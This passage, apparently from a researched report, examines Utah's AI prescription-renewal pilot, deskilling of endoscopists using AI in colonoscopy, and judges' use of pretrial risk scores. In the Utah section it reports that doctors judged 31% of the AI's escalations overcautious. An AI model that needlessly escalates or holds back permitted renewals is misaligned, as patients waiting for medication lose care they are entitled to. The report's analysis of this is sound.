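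Seven months after the January announcement, the programme was still in phase one, and most of it probably remains there. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), an article on a blog about AI in medicine, cites data that the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained and the broadcaster KUER published in October. Between January and September, patients made 2,317 requests, and the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count towards the threshold of 250, at most two drug groups can have reached it by then. The agreement's 12 months ended in October, and any extension needed a new decision, but Nonalgorithmic still described the pilot as running in November.

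### The first five months

In May the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first doctor to review them agreed with 91% of those recommendations. For the other 9%, the first doctor asked for more information and a second doctor looked at the case. At least one of the two doctors approved 97% of the recommended renewals. Doctors judged 31% of the AI's escalations overcautious.

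The published percentages imply the following results for every 1,000 cases.

| AI's decision | Doctors' view | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Renew | First doctor agreed | 655 |
| Renew | First doctor had doubts, second agreed with the AI | 43 |
| Renew | Neither doctor approved | 22 |
| Escalate | Doctor agreed | 193 |
| Escalate | Doctor thought it overcautious | 87 |

Across both kinds of decision, the AI matched the first doctor in 848 of 1,000 cases. A system that renewed everything would have matched in 742, assuming that doctors would have renewed the prescriptions the AI was overcautious in escalating. The AI was therefore distinguishing between cases, and in more than half of its disagreements with the first doctor, the AI was the more cautious.

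The 97% figure is less impressive than it looks because a second doctor saw only the renewals that the first had questioned, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but never lower it. If two doctors each independently questioned 9% of renewals, at least one would approve 99% of the renewals, but both would approve only 83%. A safety test would normally count only the renewals that both doctors approved.

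The reviewers were all Doctronic's own doctors, and they used the information the AI had gathered to judge whether a renewal was appropriate. If a patient forgot to mention a drug or the AI misunderstood an answer, the doctors' information was incomplete or wrong too. They also knew what the AI had recommended, and experiments with planted errors suggest that this alone makes agreement more likely. According to slides that the State of Utah prepared for its medical board, doctors agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. Comparing the two rates is fairer than expecting 100% agreement, but two doctors who read the same incomplete interview can agree and both be wrong.

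Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and the percentages are given without the number of cases. The October data are also puzzling because the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months but completed only about a quarter of requests over nine months. The other patients may have given up, failed the identity check, asked for a drug that was not on the list or gone to a doctor. The agreement rates probably cover only the requests that reached a recommendation.

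These figures do not measure patients' health. About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents. Doctronic analysed the cases in which its AI and the doctors disagreed, and rated the risks as minor to moderate at worst. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit, since most measures of benefit were due in later phases. An outside team that tried to misuse the system found weaknesses, though the office thought them unlikely to harm ordinary users. Because a doctor approved every renewal, the safety record reflects the AI and the doctor together and cannot show how many patients the AI would have harmed alone.

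*Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a *JAMA Health Forum* commentary, criticized the lack of a planned independent evaluation in March. The state has since started one and plans to have outsiders validate Doctronic's data. In November, the 97% agreement rate and the absence of adverse events were still Doctronic's own figures, as Nonalgorithmic points out.

The company has an interest in fewer escalations, since each one takes up a doctor's time. Its co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more of the cases where doctors had called the escalation overcautious. That would help patients who are waiting for tablets, but the system may then approve some renewals that a doctor should have seen. Agreement rates measured before such a change would no longer apply to the system in use.

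### The Medical Board's demand for suspension

Utah's Medical Licensing Board learned of the programme only after it had started. In a letter of 20 April, the board asked the state to suspend the programme immediately (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). Eleven of the board's 14 members signed the letter, arguing that every refill requires a clinical decision about dose, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works. They said that patients who keep renewing without such a decision may stay on outdated treatment for months or years.

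The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) states that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch, that a doctor was approving every renewal, and that the pilot therefore already met the standard of care. Officials also offered to share data with the board and consult it on later proposals. This is a reasonable answer to fears of immediate harm, but it doesn't address the board's main objection, which applies to the phases in which no doctor decides.

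Other organisations supported the board to different degrees. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, backed suspension in May and warned that human review would become episodic. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for strong safeguards and continued physician oversight. Researchers also worried about who was judging the AI. Perrone reported that the programme's five overseers were AI specialists and included no doctors. Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told him that Utah had in effect given a medical licence to a non-human. Penn LDI, a health-policy institute at the same university, published an argument for common standards of competence that an AI must meet before deployment. Passing an exam would not be enough, because a model can answer questions well and still behave unpredictably with patients.

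The pressure changed the programme but did not stop it. The board now has a working group that meets the office regularly, and clinicians from outside the office review new proposals. The separate thresholds for each drug group and the removal of flecainide also came after the launch. The wider rules still have gaps. Slides on the board's AI work, also from the State of Utah, list no standard way to report near misses and no clear boundary between a pilot and ordinary deployment.

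### Renewing without the full medical record

Critics also wanted Doctronic to read each patient's medical record before renewing a prescription. The Surescripts data available to the AI shows which drugs a patient collected, but not whether the patient has failing kidneys, is pregnant or was taken off a drug by a hospital last week. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) sets out three options: require the record or a free video appointment, encourage patients to agree to one of them, or change nothing.

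The office chose encouragement over a strict requirement. Doctronic must recommend one of the two on a patient's first or second visit, and record the reason if the patient declines both. The office defends this mostly by comparison with ordinary practice: covering doctors often approve refills from a queue with little individual review, telehealth doctors renew drugs for patients whose records they have never seen, and Utah already lets pharmacists give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval. A strict requirement would also exclude many of the people the pilot is meant to help, since about 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider.

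The comparison is a fair warning against judging AI by the standard of an ideal doctor, but the office concedes that the comparison is incomplete. An emergency doctor can examine the patient, and a local pharmacist may remember her. The missing information matters most in chronic disease, the kind of disease Doctronic handles.

Two of the office's other reasons are weaker. The first is that doctors still review every renewal, but those reviews will end once the pilot succeeds. The second is that the list already excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. Yet the memorandum gives kidney tests for metformin, a diabetes drug on the list, as an example of what a record would add. It also proposes that patients taking chlorthalidone, a diuretic on the list, have a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill.

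The office's proposals for the riskier drugs are more convincing because they base the amount of human review on the danger of the drug, regardless of the pilot's phase. Before renewing certain blood thinners, the AI would ask about bleeding, new painkillers and planned operations, and would send the case to a doctor if any answer was worrying. The patient would start with a 30-day supply, see a doctor at about 90 days and have a doctor's review twice a year after that.

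The memorandum also dealt with Doctronic's terms of service, which stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped claims at $200 or six months' fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed to remove the disclaimer and lift the cap for AI renewals. Companies in the sandbox must now carry insurance that covers harm caused by the AI, or set aside their own money to cover it.

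### The argument from access to care

The strongest argument for the programme is that it helps patients who would otherwise get no prescription. Medical Economics' *Utah lets AI refill chronic prescriptions in state-backed pilot program* (2026) describes a patient who runs out of blood-pressure pills and can't get an appointment. According to Doctronic's proposal, all but five of Utah's counties are short of primary care doctors in at least part of the county. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment, whereas the AI can renew a prescription in minutes, even at night.

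Doctronic and the state both cite an estimate that not taking medicines as prescribed kills 125,000 Americans each year and costs $100 billion or more. Easier renewals would prevent only some of these deaths, and nobody has yet measured how many. People also miss doses because they forget, dislike the side effects or can't afford the drug. Pavelle attributes about 30% of the problem to difficulty getting a prescription, and even that share seems to include cost.

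Whether the benefit of easier access outweighs the risk depends on who uses the service. Suppose that 1,000 people renew through the AI, that 100 of them would otherwise have gone a month without their tablets, and that the AI renews ten prescriptions a doctor would have stopped. The programme does more good than harm if a wrong renewal is, on average, less than ten times as harmful as a missed month. If most users have good doctors and only want to save time, so that just ten would have missed a month, a wrong renewal must be less harmful on average than a missed month for the programme to do more good than harm. The office admits that it does not know what kind of patients choose the service. It could find out by asking them what they would have done without it.

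A quick renewal can also make patients who have a doctor miss a useful visit. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* points out that doctors use the end of a prescription to bring patients in, and may then find a new problem or offer preventive care. Patients without a doctor have no such visit to lose, so the same service could help them while slightly harming patients who have one.

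### First prescriptions for acne

By October 2026, Utah had expanded the experiment. *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (Bruce, 2026) lists pilots by Doctronic, Legion Health, Nolla Health and August AI, and reports that the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had joined. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) also lists a pilot in which the company Expect Fitness will provide physical therapy after childbirth.

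August AI and Legion Health handle prescription renewals, and Legion's are for psychiatric drugs. The Utah Department of Commerce says Legion's AI can't renew antipsychotics or benzodiazepines (a class of sedatives) and must pass a patient to a clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania or pregnancy.

Nolla's AI goes further than renewal, since it is allowed to diagnose acne and write the first prescription. An AI that renews a drug relies on a doctor's earlier diagnosis, but Nolla's has to make the diagnosis itself, so it can also mistake another skin disease for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) gives a starting price of $4.99 a month.

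The state has compensated with tighter limits. Nolla's AI can prescribe only creams and other treatments applied to the skin, never tablets, and it must refuse or escalate severe cases, patients under 18 and anyone who is pregnant or breastfeeding. At first, two independent doctors must both approve each prescription, a stricter standard than the one used for Doctronic's 97% figure. To reach the next stage, the AI must agree with doctors at least 95% of the time over hundreds of cases and never miss a condition that requires it to stop. Doctors then review prescriptions weekly after they are issued, and later audit at least 10% each month. With these limits, a first prescription for acne cream may well be safer than a repeat renewal of a blood thinner.

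### A legal definition of meaningful review

On 24 November the office published a draft law on clinical AI for the legislature's 2027 session. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes its main provisions. Under the draft, review is meaningful only if a licensed clinician with the power to change or reject the AI's output examines it for the individual patient before it takes effect. Checking a sample, checking afterwards or confirming only that a form is complete does not count. Neither does letting the system go ahead unless a clinician stops it, or review by someone with too many cases, too little time or too little information.

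The last of these exclusions is close to a legal definition of nominal review. Doctronic's phase one would count as meaningful review under the state's draft if its doctors had enough time and information, which is uncertain when they see only what the AI collected. Phases two and three would not count, although in April the state had called the sampling in phase three "continued clinical oversight".

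The draft allows systems to act before a doctor has looked only under sandbox agreements, which cannot waive liability for malpractice. Since these agreements are temporary, an AI that passed all three phases would still have no permanent right to prescribe. Federal policy, however, could encourage autonomous systems, because a draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, test paying for AI that performs clinical work on its own.

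## Colonoscopy and the loss of skill

Under Utah's draft law, a clinician's review counts only if she has enough time and information. She also needs the skill to recognise a mistake, and she may lose that skill if an AI does much of the work. The most direct evidence comes from colonoscopy, where hospitals already count what each doctor finds and some doctors work with AI on some days and without it on others. AI helps them find more growths that could turn into cancer. A Polish study suggests that after doctors start using AI, they find fewer growths without it than they did before, but studies in Japan and Norway found no such decline.

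### What the AI does and what hospitals count

In a colonoscopy, a doctor called an endoscopist passes a flexible camera to the far end of the large bowel and inspects its wall while slowly pulling the camera out. She looks for growths called polyps, especially adenomas, a type that can become cancer. Detection software analyses the live video and draws a box around anything that looks like a polyp, sometimes with a sound. This is semi-automation because the doctor decides whether the marked area is a polyp and whether to remove it. She also still has to bring the whole bowel wall into view, because the software can't mark a polyp that the camera never shows.

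The adenoma detection rate is the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer or die of it. The measure is crude, because a patient with five adenomas counts the same as a patient with one. It also usually leaves out sessile serrated lesions, which can lead to cancer too and are harder to spot.

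### Detection with AI

Sánchez describes a randomised trial by Repici and colleagues in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate from 40.4% to 54.8% among 685 patients. The gain was concentrated in adenomas smaller than 10 mm. Other trials have found smaller gains. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) cites an analysis of 44 trials in which the rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without it.

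Studies in ordinary hospitals have often failed to reproduce these gains, but a large American one did. *Impact of Availability of Computer-Aided Detection Devices on Adenoma Detection During Colonoscopy* (Dominitz, Gawron and McKee, 2026) covers more than 334,000 colonoscopies at hospitals for US veterans. Randomly chosen facilities received AI devices, and their adenoma detection rate rose from 50.7% to 54.9%. The rate at control facilities fell from 51.8% to 51.1%, so AI added about five percentage points. Even doctors who started with rates above 65% improved, according to GI & Hepatology News' *AI colonoscopy tool boosts adenoma detection in VA network, study finds*. The facilities with AI did not find more cancers or sessile serrated lesions.

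No randomised trial has yet shown that finding these extra adenomas leads to fewer cancers. GI & Hepatology News' *AI-assisted colonoscopy linked to higher adenoma detection* (2026) describes an analysis of US health records in which cancers between examinations were nearly half as common with AI, but it compared AI with earlier practice, and other things may have changed too. The American Gastroenterological Association makes no recommendation for or against AI because the evidence on cancer and deaths is so uncertain. Calafiore's *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (2026) reports that a large European trial is now measuring both.

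### The fall in unaided detection in Poland

At the end of 2021, four Polish centres installed AI as part of a randomised trial that switched it on or off according to the date. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation with those done without it in the three months after. They left out the first 100 colonoscopies at each centre after installation so that doctors could get used to the system. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years' experience.

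Before they began using AI, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). Afterwards, when they worked with the AI off, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Detection of advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, did not change. If the doctors did get worse, the additional growths they missed were mostly less dangerous ones.

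Budzyń and colleagues suspect that doctors who get used to the AI's prompts become less motivated and less focused without them. This is plausible because an earlier eye-tracking experiment found that endoscopists' eyes moved less across the screen when they used AI. But all four centres in their study received AI, so there was no comparison group, and anything else that changed that winter could have lowered detection.

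The mix of patients changed. Poland suspended its bowel-screening programme on 1 January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The later patients were slightly younger, and younger people have fewer adenomas. The fall in adenoma detection remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex, but they did not know why more than a third of the patients had come. They also had no record of how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not check whether the doctors were hurrying.

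The detection rate with the AI switched on is another reason for doubt. It was 25.3%, lower than the 28.4% that doctors had achieved before they had AI. Regular use may have made them so much less attentive that the AI could not make up for it. Or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas, which would lower the rate whether the AI was on or off. The study does not show which explanation is correct.

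The fall also varied a good deal between centres. The published counts give these rates for colonoscopies without AI.

| Centre | Before AI arrived | After AI arrived | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 21.0% | 8.4 |
| 2 | 21.7% | 20.9% | 0.8 |
| 3 | 39.7% | 27.6% | 12.1 |
| 4 | 22.9% | 19.0% | 3.8 |
| All | 28.4% | 22.4% | 6.0 |

UCSF CODEX's *AI exposure and clinicians deskilling in colonoscopy* takes this to mean that the best performers are at the greatest risk. It could also be regression to the mean, because a centre with an unusually high rate over three months has probably been lucky, so its next rate will tend to be closer to average. That would explain why the rates moved closer together, but not why all four fell, unless the researchers had picked centres with unusually high rates. Five of the 19 endoscopists, the only women in the group, account for about two-thirds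 of the shortfall. This suggests a local change at one or two centres may have mattered more than a general effect of AI on attention.

If the fall is real, earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefit of AI. Yuichi Mori, a co-author of the Polish study, says in Healthcare in Europe's *Using AI support makes endoscopists lose skills, study finds* that doctors in those trials may have performed worse without AI because they used it for other patients. The veterans' study largely avoids this problem because its control facilities had not received the devices.

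### No decline in Japan or Norway

*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo et al., 2025) followed one Japanese centre that installed AI in half of its endoscopy rooms. The study matched 2,356 patients examined with AI between 2021 and 2023 to 2,356 similar patients examined without it, and kept a running tally of detection. Doctors who started with an adenoma detection rate of at least 25% maintained a higher rate when they worked without AI. The others showed no significant change.

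This study has the opposite weakness from the Polish one, because doctors may improve with experience over three years, which could hide a loss caused by AI. The matched groups also differed, with 31 invasive cancers among patients examined without AI and 16 among those examined with it. *Reply to Henry and East*, the Japanese researchers' response to critics, attributes this gap to unmeasured differences between the patients, since doctors would hardly need AI to see cancers that averaged about two centimetres across.

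*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports how often 13 endoscopists in Norway found a polyp of at least 5 mm before they had AI, while they used it and after they stopped using it. The study covers 5,013 colonoscopies. Among six experienced doctors, the detection rate was 28.3% before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The confidence interval for the change from before AI to afterwards includes a fall of about five percentage points, so a moderate loss is possible.

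Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may be temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Doctors who expect to use AI again soon may search less carefully without it. Such a lapse in attention fits the Polish timing better than a loss of ability does. Doctors with decades of experience, who still did nearly half of their colonoscopies without AI, are unlikely to have forgotten how to find polyps within three months. But the Japanese doctors also worked with and without AI during the same period, and their detection did not decline.

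The Norwegian study could also have missed a real loss, because it did not count polyps under 5 mm, which may be the ones that inattentive doctors overlook. AI did not significantly change what the experienced Norwegian doctors found, so they may never have come to depend on it. Still, the simplest explanation for the results of all three studies is that much of the Polish fall had causes other than AI. The evidence that experienced endoscopists lose their skill is weak, especially for a lasting loss.

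Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for one period with AI and another without it, in random order. These trials could detect a temporary loss of skill, but a lasting loss would carry over into the next period and distort the comparison. To measure lasting loss, researchers could randomly assign doctors to a year with or without AI, then have both groups work unaided for several months while recording inspection times. Detecting a fall in the detection rate from 28% to 22% would take about 800 unaided colonoscopies in each group, and a fall to 25% about 3,400. The trial would need more than this, because patients of the same doctor tend to have similar results. The US veterans' hospitals would have been a good place for such a trial, but they have decided to buy AI for every facility.

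### Trainees who learn with AI

An experienced doctor can lose a skill, while a trainee may never learn it or may learn it wrongly. In *Ontological deskilling*, Germenis (2026) similarly distinguishes among skills that fade through disuse, judgment that AI distorts, and the "never-skilling" that Oettl and colleagues describe. A doctor may recover a lost skill with practice, but one who never had it may not notice the gap.

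AI helps inexperienced endoscopists detect more adenomas while they are using it. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists*, an analysis of five randomised trials, reports a detection rate of 46.2% with AI and 38.2% without it. The trials measured performance with the tool, so they don't show what the endoscopists learned from it.

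The Norwegian study included seven less experienced doctors, who had done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies. Their rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they stopped using it. The last figure was not significantly higher than the first once the researchers adjusted for differences between the doctors. The doctors apparently neither gained nor lost skill from using AI, though three of them did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final period. All seven had learned the basics before they used AI. A retrospective study by Orzeszko and colleagues, which *Reply to Henry and East* cites, found that including AI in initial training improved trainees' later colonoscopies.

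Learning the skill wrongly is harder to detect. Dominitz, who led the veterans' study, asks whether trainees will learn to look for green boxes instead of polyps. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov add that current systems do not warn doctors when they have left part of the bowel wall out of view. A trainee with poor technique may therefore see few boxes and conclude that the bowel is clear. According to an editorial that Calafiore describes, AI could be a crutch that hides such weaknesses until somebody takes it away.

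### Unaided performance in other work

Experiments outside medicine give stronger evidence that AI help can interfere with learning. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a randomised trial by the AI company Anthropic in which 52 software engineers did a basic coding task, half of them with an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The assisted engineers did especially badly on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to check an AI's work.

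*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, 2026) reports randomised trials with 1,222 people on tasks that included mathematical reasoning and reading comprehension. People given AI did better while they had it, but once it was removed, they did worse and gave up more often than people who had worked alone. Liu suggests that people come to expect immediate answers. This resembles the loss of motivation that Budzyń and colleagues suspect in endoscopists.

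Longer use can erode established skills too. Lenharo also describes a 2018 study by Tapani Rinta-Kahila of accountants who had used a non-AI automated system for more than a decade. When they lost the system, they found they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks. Rinta-Kahila expects law to suffer too, since AI is taking over basic tasks that once trained junior staff. This is a prediction, but much legal work is close to reading comprehension. A junior lawyer who always has an AI summarise judgments might hand in good memos and still be unable to tell when a summary has left out the point that decides the case.

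### An argument against both kinds of automation

Deskilling counts against semi-automation because it weakens the human check. By the earlier calculation, a doctor who corrects 40% of an AI's errors and wrongly changes 6% of its right answers raises accuracy from 80% to 83.2%. If her skill fades until she corrects only 20% of the errors, accuracy falls to 79.2%, which is worse than the AI alone.

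But full automation removes the practice altogether, leaving no skilled people to fall back on. If the software fails, if a hospital withdraws it, or if an update makes it worse, somebody has to do the work or at least notice the problem. Bainbridge saw the same difficulty in industrial plants. Testing new systems also requires people with the skill. In the trial of the retinal test, for example, the researchers judged the AI against answers from expert human graders.

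Both arguments still matter, because reviewing an AI's output and taking over when it fails require different people. Every doctor who reviews the output has to be skilled enough to correct it, but a few experts who keep practising may be enough to take over. A small group of radiologists could read scans for many hospitals if the AI failed. Colonoscopy is harder to cover this way because the expert has to be in the room with the patient.

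### When lost skill does not matter

Some skills are no longer worth keeping. In *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (Tanner, 2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade recalls worrying that younger colleagues who trained in keyhole and robotic surgery would not know how to open the abdomen when something went wrong. Fifteen or twenty years later, surgeons could handle many of those complications with the newer techniques, so the old skill mattered less. Patients in the intervening years still needed surgeons who had it.

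Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter published under the Polish study's title, argue that doctors may be shifting their effort elsewhere. An endoscopist who focuses less on spotting polyps can focus more on exposing the whole bowel wall and deciding which growths matter. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this shift harmful only if hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the AI is absent or wrong.

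The overall effect on patients therefore depends heavily on how often the AI is absent. Suppose that AI adds 4.9 percentage points to the detection rate when it is on, as in the veterans' study, and that doctors lose 6 points when it is off, as in Poland. Patients as a group gain if the AI is on in more than 55% of colonoscopies. If it is on in 99% of them, the loss of skill barely lowers the average detection rate. The calculation is only illustrative because the figures come from different countries. It also assumes that the AI fails at random, and a fault that affected every hospital at once would be far more serious.

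The AI must also find everything that skilled doctors used to find. Sessile serrated lesions are a concern because the veterans' hospitals did not find more of them with AI, although *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence‐Based Computer‐Aided Detection Systems for Colorectal Polyps* suggests that the same device may help in trials. If doctors search less carefully and the AI does not make up for it, they could miss these lesions while the adenoma detection rate, which does not count them, continues to rise.

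### Practice without AI and other remedies

The most common proposal is regular practice with the AI off. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend it for practising doctors, either in routine work or on a simulator, and Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend it for trainees. The evidence for it is poor. The Polish doctors already worked without AI for nearly half of their patients, and if deskilling caused their decline, this unaided work did not prevent it. The Japanese doctors also worked without AI and showed no decline. Practice may work better when somebody tells the doctor what she missed, which doesn't happen on an ordinary day without AI.

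Practicing without AI can also harm patients. US veterans' hospitals perform about 240,000 colonoscopies a year. If they switched the AI off for a tenth of them, then based on the study's figures, about 1,200 more patients a year would go home with no adenoma found when AI would have helped the doctor find one. Most of these adenomas would be small. Practicing on recorded videos with known polyps would avoid this harm and give doctors immediate feedback, but it would not give them practice handling the camera.

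Van de Sande and colleagues also want hospitals to audit performance with and without AI separately, and Sánchez proposes similar checks but says they need testing first. An audit of one doctor would be slow to reveal a problem, because after 100 unaided colonoscopies the margin of error on a 28% detection rate is about nine points either way, larger than the decline seen in Poland. Hospitals would have to pool results from many doctors or test each doctor on the same set of videos.

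Proposals for trainees conflict. Pedersen and colleagues would give AI to beginners first, because they gain most from it, while the editorial on the veterans' study questions whether trainees should have it at all. A programme could teach unaided searching first and allow AI once a trainee reaches a set standard, but the Norwegian results support this order only indirectly. In a reply to letters about their study, Budzyń and two colleagues suggest techniques that make doctors think before they accept a prompt, but researchers have yet to show that these preserve skill in colonoscopy. Mori told Lenharo that there is "no established solution against deskilling right now".

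## Judges with risk scores before trial

While doctors in the planted-error experiments often accepted advice they should have rejected, American judges in two randomised trials who saw a defendant's computed risk score departed from its recommendation in a quarter to a half of cases. In the first trial, the score did not measurably improve their decisions, and following it automatically would have led to more unnecessary bail. In the second, whether the score helped depends on how much harm one thinks bail does.

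### From a criminal record to a score

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the defendant waits for trial at home or in jail. She can release him on a promise to return, require a cash deposit (bail), or in some cases order him held without bail. If he can't pay, he stays in jail, although no court has convicted him. The Supreme Court held in 1987 that liberty is the norm and that detention before trial is a carefully limited exception.

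Dozens of American jurisdictions give their judges the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points-based tool that the Laura and John Arnold Foundation (now Arnold Ventures) paid researchers to develop. It uses nine facts, which are the defendant's age and eight facts about his charges and record. It does not use race or gender. The foundation's *Public Safety Assessment* (2016) explains how these facts become points.

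Suppose police arrest a 21-year-old man for shoplifting. He has another charge pending, one earlier conviction for a misdemeanour (a minor offence), and a missed court date from last year.

| Fact | Points for missing court | Points for a new arrest | Points for a new violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 22 or younger | – | 2 | – |
| Another charge pending | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Earlier misdemeanour conviction | 1 | 1 | 1 |
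| One missed court date in the past two years | 2 | 1 | – |
| Total | 4 of 7 | 7 of 13 | 2 of 7 |
| Result | 4 on a scale of 1 to 6 | 5 on a scale of 1 to 6 | No flag |

At 23, with the same record, he would score 4 for a new arrest instead of 5. If prosecutors dropped the pending charge, he would score 3. The missed court date counts the same whether he overslept or was in hospital, and the tool ignores his job and family.

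A local formula then combines the scores with the county's policies to produce a recommendation, such as release with regular check-ins. The judge can reject it, so the decision is semi-automated. Scoring itself is fully automated, because APPR's *PSA Requirements* (2022), the rules for using the tool, forbid staff to calculate the scores by hand.

These are simple statistical tools, not language models. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026), a review of research on risk scores in criminal courts, reports that the PSA's weights appear to come from logistic regression, a standard statistical method, with the results rounded to whole numbers. The review found only one tool in use that relies on machine learning, at Pennsylvania's parole board. More complex methods may add little when a tool has only a few facts about each person.

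Risk scores predict only moderately well whether a defendant will miss court or face a new arrest. In a review that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, six pretrial tools were tested on how often they gave a higher score to a defendant who went on to do either than to one who did neither. The rates ranged from 64% to 73%, where a coin toss would get 50% and a perfect tool 100%.

### What judges did with the scores

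In 2011, Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk assessment when deciding bail. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist, examined more than a million criminal cases there in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018). Judges changed how they set bail, but they released only slightly more defendants, and over time they went back to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences rose along with the releases.

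A recommendation can affect a judge even when it contains no new information. *Algorithmic Help* (2023), from the newsletter Plausibly Exogenous, reports that Kentucky's judges already saw risk scores before June 2011, when the state added recommendations for defendants whose scores fell below a cut-off. Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, found that recommending leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases. One explanation is that a judge who follows official advice risks less blame if the defendant then offends. Some of the blame would fall on the machine instead of the person, which is the reverse of the "liability sponge".

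Virginia introduced a score for sentencing in 2003, mainly to keep low-risk offenders out of prison. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a study by Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, who found that judges often departed from the score. Judges tended to be more lenient with young defendants and harsher with black ones. Leniency towards the young was not necessarily a mistake, because although young people reoffend more, which raises their scores, a judge may also think that youth makes a person less blameworthy. In a simulation, following the score strictly would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending. The score's influence on judges shrank over the years.

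Judges also vary widely in how often they follow a risk tool's recommendations. Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024) found in *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment* that when a tool recommended release, 15% of judges followed it less than 40% of the time and 22% followed it more than 70% of the time. Judges who usually followed it released more than three times as many defendants as those who seldom did, yet their defendants reoffended no more often, and racial disparities in their detention decisions were smaller. The area a judge represents partly predicts how often she follows the tool, so the two groups may have faced different defendants. Still, the results suggest that judges who seldom followed the tool were detaining many people with no gain in safety.

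Overriding a score helps only if the judge knows something useful that the score leaves out. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) tested this with bail decisions in one American city. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm would have, and most did no better than if they had picked the cases to override at random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi note that the study covered only 62 judges, so this group was about six people. These judges were less likely than the others to release defendants whose cases combined a violent charge with aggravating circumstances. The less successful judges were more likely to jail people with an address in another state, which predicted little.

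### Outcomes that the decision hides

To evaluate a judge's decision to override a risk score, researchers need to know what the defendant would have done if released, which nobody can observe if the judge jailed him. They also cannot assume that he would have behaved like released defendants with the same score, because the judge may have jailed him for a reason missing from the data, such as a threat against a witness.

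Jon Kleinberg and colleagues partly solved this problem in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), which Dyevre and Shahvaroughi summarise. They used cases from New York City, where courts assign cases to judges largely at random and some judges are more lenient than others. Suppose a strict judge releases 70 of every 100 defendants and a lenient one releases 90. Their defendants are similar, so the lenient judge's 20 extra releases show how defendants behave when released if the strict judge would have jailed them. Even the most lenient judges jailed some defendants, so the researchers tried a range of assumptions about how those defendants would have behaved.

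Their algorithm was a machine-learning model, more complex than the PSA. In simulations, letting it choose whom to release cut failures, mostly missed court dates, by up to 24.7% with the same number of people in jail, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% with no more failures. Racial disparities could fall at the same time.

The judges' main weakness was inconsistency. Stricter judges jailed additional people from across the whole range of risk, rather than the next-riskiest defendants. Judges also gave too much weight to the current charge, releasing high-risk people accused of something minor and treating low-risk people as dangerous when the charge was serious. A model trained only to imitate the judges did better than they did, perhaps because it copied their general policy without their lapses.

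These gains are simulated and depend on assumptions about judges' aims. Ashesh Rambachan reanalysed the same data with weaker assumptions and estimated that at least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes in predicting risk, according to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi. Replacing judges' decisions only where they made such mistakes improved results, but whether the algorithm should replace all their decisions depended on policy preferences. The argument for replacing only some decisions resembles the one for dividing mammograms between radiologists and an AI.

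### The trial in Dane County

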